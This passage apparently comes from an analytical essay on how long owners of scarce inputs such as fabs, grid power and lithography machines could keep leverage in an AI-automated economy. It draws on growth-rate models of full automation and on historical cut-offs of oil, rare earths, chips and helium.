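| Fab for advanced chips | About 4 years | Chips already working | Two besides TSMC, both weaker | 11,000 | 175,000 |
| Grid power | About 2 years, with on-site gas | Backup fuel for a day or two, sometimes none; rented generators | Rarely another grid; at least 22 makers of on-site equipment | 46,000 | 110,000 |
| Data center | About 2 years in the US | Spare room elsewhere | Many, if they have room | 46,000 | 110,000 |
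| High-bandwidth memory | About 3 years | Chips already working | Two besides any one maker | 11,000 | 99,000 |
| Large transformers | About 3 years | Working units; utilities' spares | Several makers; one US source of core steel | 9,000 | 82,000 |
| Advanced packaging | About 2 years | Chips already working | A few, mostly smaller | 11,000 | 44,000 |
| Large gas turbines | 5 years or more, or about 2 with smaller engines instead | Working units; resold places in the queue | Two besides any one big maker | 9,000 | 37,000 |
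| Lithography machines | Unknown | Machines already in fabs | None | Close to 0 | Unknown |

The fab comes first only because the company wants to grow so fast. If the company only replaced the 10 chips that fail each year, four years without a fab would cost it 29,000, while two years without power would cost it 73,000. Even with the growth, a fab's refusal must last a little over three years to do as much damage as the two-year power cut. While chips are scarce, the fab's owner can wait that long because it can sell the same chips to the company's rivals.

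## How fast a fully automated industry could copy itself

People build every replacement in that table, and the waits depend on how many skilled workers there are and how many factories their employers have been willing to open. Cotra and Lee disagree about when robots could take over this work. If robots did take it over, the equipment itself would limit growth, because a factory can fill a second factory with machines only as fast as it can make them. That speed matters to owners of power plants and fabs because it sets the shortest time in which someone could build a competing plant or fab.

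In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, tries to calculate how fast a fully automated industry could copy itself. His method is easier to follow in an economy with two industries than in one with hundreds.

### Two industries, worked by hand

Imagine that all equipment is of two kinds. Factory equipment makes every new machine, including robots, power plants and more factory equipment. Power plants run the factories. Robots do all the work, and nobody consumes anything. Suppose also that:

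- a unit of factory equipment makes one unit of new equipment a year, if it has electricity;
- one unit of power plant can run four units of factory equipment;
- a tenth of all equipment wears out each year.

An economy with 100 units of equipment could divide them in many ways:

| Factory equipment | Power plants | Factory equipment with power | New equipment per year | Left after replacing what wore out |
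|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

The best split is 80 and 20, which uses everything. The economy then grows at 70% a year, and if it adds new equipment in the same proportions it can keep that up. New equipment also starts making equipment as soon as it is in place, so the stock roughly doubles in a year. (The doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, which here gives 0.99 years.)

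The growth rate depends on how much equipment it takes to make more equipment, how fast equipment wears out, and how much of it has to be in power plants. It doesn't depend on wages or prices. If a power plant of the same size could run only two units of factory equipment, the best split would be 67% in factories and 33% in power plants. Growth would fall to 57% a year, and doubling would take 1.2 years.

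### The same sum with 398 industries

Binder does this with American government data on 398 industries. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other, so they show how much steel and electricity go into a dollar's worth of machinery. Other tables give the buildings and equipment that each industry holds and how fast they wear out. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. It is named after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it.

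If labor were free and plants kept their current hours, Binder finds, the American economy could grow at 61% a year and double in 1.1 years. If plants ran around the clock with pauses for maintenance, as in a wartime mobilization, the rate would be 85%. He then takes off the costs one by one:

| Assumption added (plants running around the clock) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
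| Free labor | 85% | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost something | 79% | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy need twice as much equipment | 70% | 1 year |
| New equipment takes time to come into use | 59% | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 32% | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast the economy could double. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it can work around the clock. The cost of computing is much less certain because it depends on an estimate of the human brain's processing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. But even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much, the economy would double in about two years at today's working hours.

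Construction time slows growth more. To get 59%, Binder assumes that the materials in a new building wait six months on average before they are useful. That corresponds to about a year of construction, because most of them don't arrive on the first day. With four years of construction, the average wait would be two years. That alone would cut the growth rate from about 75% to 48%, by his figures. At that rate, the economy would still double in under a year and a half.

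Energy may be the larger problem. By Binder's estimate, building enough equipment to make the economy four times bigger would use up most of the remaining oil. At 2030 costs, the economy would grow 50% a year on nuclear power alone and 45% on solar panels with four hours of battery storage, compared with 79% on fossil fuels. Binder has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage would not be enough. A later article, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), puts the doubling time without fossil fuels closer to two years than one.

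Today's economy doesn't grow like this because, as Trammell said, extra equipment is of little use without extra workers. Binder adds that people therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

The calculation is hard to dismiss as an economic argument because it uses recorded quantities and existing production methods. Tables for other rich countries give similar rates. But it assumes full automation. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder has shown that an industrial explosion is possible but has said very little about how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, writing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right.

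### Starting from the economy that exists

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only with the right mix of industries, and no country has that mix. In the fastest-growing version of the American economy, machinery makes up about 17% of output, compared with about 1% now.

Suppose that in the two-industry economy, 75 of the 100 units make things for people and have to go on doing so. Of the rest, 20 are factory equipment and 5 are the power plants that run it. The factories make 20 new units a year, but 10 of those replace worn-out equipment, including shops and houses. That leaves 10, so the economy begins by growing at 10% a year instead of 70%. If all the additional units go into factories and power plants, the total doubles in about three years, again in about another year and a half, and again in another 1.2 years.

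Binder models the same shift for the American economy with 71 industries, keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months because they start so small. Electricity grows slowest of the important industries because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment relative to its output. Binder expects it to double about four years after full automation and again two years later. Demolishing shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

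Starting small delays a rival supplier less than one might expect. In a simpler version of the model, if investors put 13% of national income each year into a separate robot-run industry, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The difference is only seven years because nearly all the growth comes from the robot industry reinvesting its own output.

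### Four to eight months, and what that leaves out

Companies chose today's production methods when labor was expensive and interest rates were low. Binder argues in a later part of the series that robot-run companies would choose differently and could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months using only methods that people have already used somewhere.

Factories without workers don't need offices, parking lots or payroll departments. In an economy doubling every year, it would also make sense to build cheap machines that wear out quickly, because a machine built to last 30 years does nearly all its work after the economy has grown so large that the machine's output hardly matters. Some old methods would be worth reviving too. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per ton of steel, which is a good trade if the workers are cheap robots.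 For 97 industries whose products haven't changed too much, Binder's model selects the best methods from American tables going back to 1947.

The evidence for these savings varies a lot in strength. It is strong for doing without offices, but Binder says that his upper limits on how much cheaper companies could make each kind of machine and building came from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and aren't based on measurements. The four-month end of the range also depends on how many old methods one counts as comparable.

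Binder's treatment of waiting matters more for leverage. He counts the time needed to make a thing but not the time spent queueing for it, so a large transformer counts as three months of work, although buyers wait years for one. He also leaves out all the time that permits take. That makes sense for the long run, because an industry that doubles every year can build more transformer factories. But in the first years after a refusal, when an owner would be using its leverage, the customer would still be in the queue.

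### Before and after the robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought divide the process into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. Then robot factories take over and build more robot factories, with the first doublings taking about a year. The last stage is nanotechnology, machinery built at the scale of molecules, which could copy itself much faster.

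Binder's tables support the figure for robot factories. The tenfold gain and the speeds for nanotechnology are estimates from analogy. Nobody has run an economy on instructions from AI systems, and the closest thing to self-copying molecular machinery is a living cell. Some bacteria divide in under an hour, so fast copying is physically possible, but this is little evidence that anyone could make bacteria-like machines that produce transformers.

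The stage in which AI manages human workers deserves more attention from owners than it gets, because it needs no robots. A rival power company with a tenth of an incumbent's output would catch up if it alone increased its output tenfold. If the incumbent used the same AI managers and made the same gain, the rival would still produce a tenth as much.

### Robots as companies make them now

So far this assumes that there are enough robots. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research organization Epoch AI, start from the factories that exist. They find that robot production has been doubling about every three years on average, with large differences between types:

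| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Industrial arm | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drone | about 16 million | about 2.7 years |

Denain and Rivière think the figure for humanoid robots, which seems to support Binder, is probably an anomaly. Production started from almost nothing, and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity because the robots can't yet do much useful work.

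The tightest limit on humanoid production is the precision reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint that turns fast, weak rotation into slow, strong rotation. A humanoid needs one at every major joint, usually 20 to 40 in total. If every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, there would be enough for about 500,000 robots a year, some 30 times the 2025 output. At Binder's figure of four workers per robot, a year's production would replace two million people, a small share of the world's workforce. Robots with elaborate hands would need more reducers, including tiny ones that today's suppliers may not be equipped to make.

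Denain and Rivière expect the cap to rise. Making reducers takes precision but no clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding. If robots suddenly became useful enough to replace manual workers, reducer output might rise 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. They also look at past production surges, such as American tanks in the Second World War and drones for the war in Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. For mature types of robot, that would mean doubling every 10 to 16 months.

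Those rates come close to Binder's, and Denain and Rivière reach them with human engineers and factory workers, since they mostly leave out robots building robots. But a wartime rush uses idle capacity and takes over car plants, growing one product at the expense of others, so it can't show that everything could double together. Opening a factory also takes six to nine months in China at best, and two years or more in most Western countries. If the rush began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière would expect 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million if things went well.

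### Whether chips would hold everything back

An average growth rate can hide one industry that grows much more slowly than the rest. A reader of Binder's first essay suggested that advanced chipmaking is that industry. It is so complicated and slow to expand that doubling it every year with current technology might be very hard, however much money people spent. The reader thought chipmaking might become the main limit on growth only after several doublings.

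Binder replied that he didn't see how chips would be the bottleneck once the economy had adjusted. They are a small part of the equipment it needs, and an economy can make up for slow construction by building more at once. Suppose fabs are 0.3% of what an economy builds and each takes three years to build. If the economy doubles every year, it will be eight times bigger when a new fab opens, so it has to start eight times as many fabs as its present size requires. Fabs would then be 2.4% of what it builds, which it could manage.

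He added that he hadn't studied chips in detail and might have missed the problem because chipmaking is hidden inside a larger industry. A later essay accounts for the time a wafer spends in a fab and the time needed to get a new fab working, but assumes AI could cut both to about a third.

His reply covers cost and construction time but not the successive rounds of corrections that a new fab needs. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even a perfect analyst would have to run real wafers to see where defects appear. Starting eight fabs at once might let engineers try eight changes per round, but it wouldn't make each round shorter. Once one fab works, others could copy it, which is what Binder's calculation is about. But a customer that TSMC refused to supply would be building its first fab.

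Chipmaking machines may be as hard to get as the knowledge. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that ASML will be the biggest constraint on AI computing by 2030, while power in the United States will not be a problem. If he is right, the chokepoint is moving in the opposite direction from the one Quaglione expects. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* likewise judges that making more chips probably has the longest delays of the ways AI could speed up its own improvement.

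In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt conclude that a shortage of skilled people will limit how much computing the world can build by 2034, although they think a large expansion is plausible. This limit strengthens fab owners' position less than it seems to, because automation would remove it if AI systems could learn the skills. Cotra and Lee disagree about whether they could.

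Slow chipmaking wouldn't necessarily slow everything else at once. Suppose an economy begins with 16 times the chips its robots need, chip capacity doubles every three years, and all other equipment doubles every year. The spare chips last six years. After that, the robots can multiply only as fast as the chips, unless better software lets each chip run more of them. Binder estimates that one server could replace more than a hundred workers, which implies a large surplus of chips. He has also said that if AI needed 1,000 times as much computing as the human brain, growth could slow badly, though he doesn't expect such inefficiency to last.

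Other slow steps could have the same effect. The economists Jones and Tonetti, who call these steps weak links, estimate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had still improved as they did, 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of people. Growth well short of that could threaten owners, because a rival that builds as much capacity as already exists only doubles the total.

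### Years until a rival catches up

A doubling time becomes a deadline once one knows how big the rival is. A supplier with 10% of the existing capacity needs 3.3 doublings to match it, and one with 1% needs 6.6. If the existing owners don't expand, the table gives the wait:

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Years from 10% | Years from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Binder's fastest case with known methods | 1.1 | 2.2 |
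| 8 months | The slow end of the same range | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 1 year | Binder's headline rate; Davidson and Hadshar's first robot factories | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 20 months | Binder's economy reinvesting half its output | 5.5 | 11 |
| 2 years | Roughly Binder's rate without fossil fuels | 6.6 | 13 |
| 3 years | Average for robots today; a guess for advanced chips | 10 | 20 |

These times start once robots can do all the work and the rival has a suitable mix of equipment. An owner in 2026 would have to add the time until robots can do all the work, which Cotra and Lee forecast, and probably a few more years for the shift towards machinery and metals.

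On these figures, fab owners would keep their leverage longer than power plant owners, perhaps by a decade or more. That depends on a guess that chip capacity would double only every three years, which nobody has established for a fully automated industry.

Existing owners can expand too. If both sides reinvest everything and grow equally fast, the rival never catches up. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. Owners who spend their income instead of reinvesting it lose that advantage. If the rival doubles every year and the owners every two years, a rival that starts at 10% of the owners' size catches up in 6.6 years, and one that starts at 1% catches up in 13. To keep its leverage, an owner has to reinvest as large a share of its income as the rivals trying to escape that leverage. Christiano's patient investor would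 do better at this than most utilities, which pay much of their profit to shareholders.

A rival also can't grow at the rates in the table while somebody is withholding one of its inputs. Suppose a customer in the two-industry economy has 80 units of factory equipment, and the grid owner cuts off all its power. The factories can't make a power plant without electricity, so the customer can't restart without the owner's consent. If the customer had kept one power plant unit of its own, a twentieth of what it needs, that unit could run four units of factory equipment. Those would make four new power plant units a year, each of which could run four more idle factory units. If power plants took no time to build, the customer would have all 20 in about nine months. If each took six months, it would need a little over two years. (Both figures ignore wear.) Because a small plant makes a permanent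 shutdown temporary, the customer should be willing to pay far more for it than its electricity is worth.

In an ordinary dispute the owner keeps selling and the two sides argue over price. An earlier example assumed that the amount the grid owner could charge above the ordinary price of 10 halves every year, so that most of the loss comes early. With a rival supply that doubles, the loss comes late. Suppose that the business starts with its own generators covering 1% of its needs, that they double every year, and that its fallback rises in proportion:

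| Year | Share of needs the business can cover | Price the grid owner can get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 54.6 |
| 3 | 8% | 51.4 |
| 4 | 16% | 47.8 |
| 5 | 32% | 40.6 |
| 6 | 64% | 26.2 |
| 6.6 | 100% | 10 |

The owner loses less than a sixth of its premium in the first four years and most of the rest in the next two and a half. An owner that judged its position by the price it was getting would not notice the danger until the rival could already build enough in a year to do without the owner.

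## How long past cut-offs of oil, rare earths and chips kept their force

Nobody has cut off an AI-run economy, so the catch-up times in the last table are only calculations. But governments have often cut off other countries' supplies of things that were hard to replace. Those cases give some idea of how long a cut-off does harm and what the government imposing it gains.

### How a trade network becomes a weapon

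In May 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement and restored sanctions, many of which applied to foreign firms with no presence in America. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that these sanctions worked largely because so much of the world's finance passes through the United States.

Farrell and Newman argue that networks of finance, communication and supply tend to grow around a few hubs. A bank that joins a payment messaging service will pick the one that most other banks already use, which makes that service even more attractive to the next bank. Businesses create these hubs to save money, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

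To use a hub against others, a government needs authority over it and also laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Acting together, the United States and its allies could both spy on people through SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment messages, and cut them off from it. On the internet, the United States could collect huge amounts of data from American companies, but it had no agency that could make those companies cut off other countries. The European Union had influence over SWIFT but nothing like the American Treasury's sanctions office, so it could act only when all its members agreed.

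Farrell and Newman also expected targets to look for ways around a hub after somebody used it against them. When the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, from American suppliers, the Chinese government seems to have started rethinking its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman thought that hubs were hard to displace in the short to medium term, but that countries would leave once the drawbacks of staying outweighed the benefits.

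### Oil in 1973 and 1974

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbors, Arab oil producers announced that they would cut output every month until Israel gave up the land it had occupied in 1967. They also stopped selling to the United States and the Netherlands, which they accused of supporting Israel. By December, Arab output had fallen by about a quarter, and world supply by somewhat less than a tenth. The official price of oil rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12 in January 1974.

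The 1973 Arab oil ban on the United States and the Netherlands did little by itself. Oil companies sent Arab oil elsewhere and supplied the two countries from other places, so the shortage spread across all importers. Farrell and Newman use oil as an example of a market with no single point of control, and 1973 fits that description because the producers could make oil scarce for everyone but couldn't choose which countries ran short.

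The Arab oil producers won little of what they had asked for when they imposed the 1973 embargo. Japan and the European Community issued statements closer to the Arab position in November 1973, and in January 1974 the United States brokered a partial Israeli withdrawal near the Suez Canal. The producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974, while Israel still held most of the land it had captured in 1967. They gained much more from the price of oil, which stayed high for over a decade.

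High oil prices also paid for substitutes. Within weeks of the embargo, Congress approved a pipeline across Alaska, which began carrying oil to the coast in 1977. Britain got its first North Sea oil in 1975, and France began building nuclear plants that supplied most of its electricity in the 1980s. By 1985, OPEC, the main exporters' cartel, produced less than a third of the world's oil, down from about half in 1973, and the price collapsed the next year.

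Importers also prepared for another cut-off by founding the International Energy Agency, whose members must hold emergency reserves and act together in a disruption. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* credits this arrangement with making importers more secure without making them self-sufficient, and proposes something similar for countries that depend on foreign AI.

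### Rare earths in 2010

In September 2010 Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim. Newspapers soon reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. The Chinese government denied it, and scholars who later checked Japanese port data found no uniform drop. Japan released the captain within days of the first reports, but China had applied other pressure too, so it isn't clear that the reported cut-off had much to do with his release.

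China mined more than 90% of the world's rare earths and tightened its export quotas for every buyer in the summer of 2010. Some prices rose about tenfold by the middle of 2011, then fell as manufacturers used less and new producers prepared to start. Japan's government helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, which was processing ore in Malaysia by about the end of 2012. An American mine reopened, but its owner went bankrupt in 2015 after prices fell. China abolished the quotas that year after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

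Japan reduced its dependence on China but did not end it. Just Security puts China's share of rare earth refining at about 90% even now. Once a scare is over, a cheap supplier can regain most of its position by selling again, because few customers will keep paying extra for a backup.

### Rare earths in 2025

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute, China began requiring export licenses for several rare earths and the magnets made from them. Freymann (2025) describes in *How to Break China's Minerals Chokehold* how, within weeks, purchasing managers on three continents were scrambling and a handful of factories were discussing shorter shifts. Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for a week because it couldn't get magnets. In June, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered the market" (quoted in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism*).

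In October the Chinese government announced much wider rules, under which foreign companies would have needed its permission to export products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. After President Trump and President Xi met at the end of the month, China suspended the rules for a year, before most of them had taken effect. The Council on Foreign Relations says China persuaded the United States to roll back tariffs and narrow some planned export limits, but attributes this partly to China's boycott of American farm goods, which hurt farm states.

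This was a better result for China than in 2010, although its share of mining was even larger then. One difference may be the institutions that Farrell and Newman emphasize. By 2025, China had an export control law and officials who issued licenses under it, so it could apply pressure openly, vary it by buyer, and offer to remove it. In 2010, China denied that it had imposed a ban, so it couldn't easily offer to lift one in exchange for something else.

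### Chips since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. The Netherlands and Japan limited their machine exports in 2023. The Dutch government had never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. From September 2023 it also required licenses for ASML's better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a longer wavelength, and a few months later it revoked some it had already granted.

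The United States wanted its chip controls to slow China down and, unlike the oil producers, didn't offer to lift them in exchange for concessions. By 2024 there were signs that the controls had worked. According to American Affairs' *The Scramble for AI Computing Power*, SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had postponed production at its newest plant by at least six months because it couldn't get equipment, and the memory maker YMTC had laid off workers.

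The controls also had gaps. Nvidia designed slower chips for China that fell just under the limits, and it took Washington a year to ban those too. Nvidia's quarterly sales to Singapore rose from about half a billion dollars before the controls to $2.7 billion a year later. American Affairs suggests that cloud companies there were renting the chips to Chinese firms, which the rules allowed. That is an inference, since a chip billed to Singapore may have gone to a data center elsewhere.

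The official evidence is firmer but covers less. In December 2025 the US Justice Department said it had broken up a ring that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of banned Nvidia chips. Congressional investigators found that Chinese companies bought about $38 billion of chipmaking equipment from the leading foreign suppliers in 2024, much more than in 2022. Most of those purchases were legal. The controls came in stages, which gave Chinese companies time to stock up on whatever might be restricted next.

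### What Chinese firms can make now

Huawei, a Chinese company that designs phone and AI chips, is the clearest example of how long it takes to replace a supply that has been cut off. American rules stopped TSMC from making Huawei's chips in 2020, and Huawei didn't sell another phone with its own advanced processor until August 2023. It says it has since shipped more than 100 million devices with these processors, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), a report in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times.

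Huawei had a working supply of chips after three years, but they are still worse than TSMC's. Lee (2026) reports in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* that an independent teardown found SMIC was packing more circuits onto each chip, but that its chips used considerably more power than competitors' chips. Lee places the process in the 7-nanometer generation, which TSMC was already selling in 2018. Yeni Akit's *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung'un ardından üçüncü sırada*, a Turkish press report, places the same process one generation later. These labels are partly marketing, so the power measurements are a better guide.

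The evidence on volume comes from people with different interests:

- An American official responsible for export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.
- The *Financial Times* reported early in 2025 that about 40% of Huawei's AI chips worked, twice the share of a year before. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and TSMC's are much higher.
- Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of its "super-nodes," which link many AI processors so that they work as one computer, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has 384 processors, the usual number for this model, that makes more than 384,000.

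Huawei's claim covers more than one year of production, so it is compatible with the American estimate. Some of the processors probably also contain parts made in Taiwan. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese customer after a chip it had made for that customer turned up inside a Huawei AI processor.

SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with about 91% of it from China, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026). TrendForce, cited by Yeni Akit, ranks SMIC third among contract chipmakers, with 5.4% of the market. But much of this is ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so the totals are a poor measure of its AI chip sales. SMIC's co-chief executive expects computing chips to stay scarce even after the middle of 2028, which suggests that Chinese buyers can't yet get all the chips they want at home.

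China's memory chips have improved too. The manufacturer CXMT announced in September that it was mass-producing its fifth generation of DRAM, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026). This DRAM isn't the stacked high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

### China's own lithography machines

*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, moving past prototypes towards limited commercial use. SMIC already makes its advanced chips with imported machines of this kind. If the Chinese machines prove reliable, Dutch export licenses will matter much less for everything that DUV can print. By its own figures, the Shanghai company SMEE's simpler dry machines have processed more than 10 million wafers and run over 92% of the time.

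Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government-backed team in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced the right light but no working chips. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. In October 2026 a startup, Langdao Silex, displayed a light source that it says produces 15 watts, but didn't switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts it three to five years from market. ASML had demonstration machines of roughly 10 watts in 2007. It introduced its 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*. The comparison is rough because the companies measure power at different points, but ASML took more than a decade to get from about 10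 watts to 250. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is also doubtful.

By the end of 2026, China had gone about seven years without EUV machines, even though it had many engineers and a government willing to pay almost anything for the machines. No other refusal described here has held up as well. It has worked because ASML is the only supplier and the machines are too big and too dependent on ASML's technicians to smuggle.

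### Selling the permitted chips

The United States has weakened its own controls on sales of Nvidia's chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. In April 2025 it stopped sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion. A few months later it let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the government got 25%.

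By then, the Chinese government wasn't sure it wanted to buy the chips. It had discouraged companies from ordering the H20, and Nvidia's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. According to press reports in January 2026, Chinese customs officers turned the H200 away, and officials then approved some orders. In September, City News Service still described advanced Nvidia chips as forbidden in mainland China.

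By refusing chips that its own AI companies want, China protects Huawei and SMIC from what happened to the American rare earth mine. If Nvidia could sell freely in China, buyers there would probably go back to it, and the next ban would hurt as much as the last one. Observers quoted by Global Times call the switch to domestic chips irreversible whatever Washington does. Global Times is state media and has reason to promote that view, but Chinese policy towards the H20 suggests that the government is committed to the switch.

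### Helium in 2026

Chip factories use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and no other gas does this as well at a reasonable price. In 2025 Qatar produced about 63 million cubic meters of helium, a third of the world's supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Early in 2026 the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar exports its helium, and Iranian missiles and drones damaged Qatar's helium-producing gas complex at Ras Laffan.

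The helium shortage caused by the Iran war tested what happens when an essential input suddenly becomes scarce, though neither side was trying to get anything from chipmakers. Taiwan was badly exposed because it had gotten nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). In March the American supplier Airgas told one customer to expect at most half its usual amount (Hindustan Times, *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI*). By autumn, spot prices had tripled.

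The helium shortage reached chipmakers, but there is little sign that it stopped them. Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota said one of its three suppliers had restricted deliveries, while SK Hynix said it had enough stock and several sources. In November a chemistry professor interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) hadn't heard of any plant closing. Chipmakers use about a fifth of the world's helium, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*, so losing a third of supply would still leave more than three times what they need. They can also outbid almost every other buyer, while a University of Chicago laboratory had to decide which of its machines to give up.

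Buyers changed suppliers quickly. By July the United States had become the largest source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). American exports have risen 70% since the war began, but CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* warns that they can't cover the gap indefinitely, and some suppliers are drawing on underground reserves. Other countries have begun to guard their supplies. China temporarily banned helium exports on July 10 (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*). Rebuilding will take much longer. In October about 17% of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas was still out of action, and EnterpriseAM's *QatarEnergy is lining up new LNG capacity and a dozen empty carriers* (2026) says it will stay out for three to five years.

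### Why the force wore off

| Case | Cost to the target | What the withholder got | Time to find substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab oil, 1973–74 | Price nearly quadrupled, for everyone | Friendlier statements; a partial Israeli pullback | 2 to 4 years for the first new fields, about 12 to break the price |
| Rare earths, 2010 | Price spike of about a year | Perhaps the captain's release | About 2 years for some ore; refining still mostly Chinese |
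| Rare earths, 2025 | Brief factory stoppages | Lower American tariffs and narrower export limits | Still under way |
| Advanced chips, since 2020 | Worse and fewer chips | Delay; later a share of Nvidia's sales | About 3 years for an inferior version |
| EUV machines, since 2019 | No access to the newest kinds of chip | Delay | More than 7 years so far |
| Helium, 2026 | Spot price tripled | Nothing; nobody made a demand | Months to change suppliers, 3 to 5 years to rebuild |

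Several of these cut-offs failed to keep the goods from the target because third parties could pass them on. Oil companies rerouted tankers, and Chinese firms could rent Nvidia chips in other countries. The owner of a power plant has more leverage because large amounts of electricity can't be smuggled. But a data center's tenant can get around a power cut-off by moving its computing abroad, whereas moving abroad was rarely practical for motorists during the 1973 oil embargo.

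Stockpiles delayed the effects of a cut-off wherever the target had warning. China's purchases of chipmaking machines gave it years, while reserves of fuel or helium give weeks or months.

Customers who weren't the target of a refusal also learn from it. The company with 100 chips would lose about 110,000 in a two-year power cut. If it thinks there is a 1% chance of such a cut in any year, a backup that prevents the loss is worth about 1,100 a year to it. If the backup costs 5,000 a year, the company won't buy it. Then the grid owner cuts off somebody else, and the company raises its estimate to 10%. The backup is now worth 11,000 a year, more than it costs. The grid's other customers are making the same calculation, so the grid owner may lose most of its leverage even if it wins the dispute.

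An owner loses less by threatening a cut-off than by carrying it out. China got its concessions in 2025 with a few months of licensing and a set of rules that it mostly didn't enforce, so it kept its customers and their money. The United States carried out its threat, and Nvidia lost most of its Chinese business. But an owner can probably make a convincing threat only once or twice before its customers start making other arrangements. If the threat alone had raised the company's estimate to 5%, the backup would be worth 5,500 a year, just enough to make the company build it. ASML's finance chief has made the same argument about a proposed American law, saying that tighter limits would push China to build its own machines, though he obviously wants to keep selling to China.

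### Where the comparison fails

The countries targeted in these cases had factories that depended on people. China had to train engineers, lure others back from abroad and wait while they learned from their mistakes. An economy with millions of AI engineers working around the clock might do much of this faster, although it would still have to wait for wafers to come out of the fab. If so, the seven years that the EUV cut-off has lasted so far are closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Someone who agrees with Lee about unwritten know-how would conclude the opposite, since such knowledge matters most here.

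Unlike a private owner, the withholders were also governments, with customs officers, allies and prosecutors to stop leaks. Even so, the United States had trouble stopping them. A company that refused to sell chips could sue resellers, but it would have no power to arrest smugglers. The targets were governments too, though, and could retaliate, as China did with rare earths. An AI company could likewise retaliate against an owner whose plant runs on its software.

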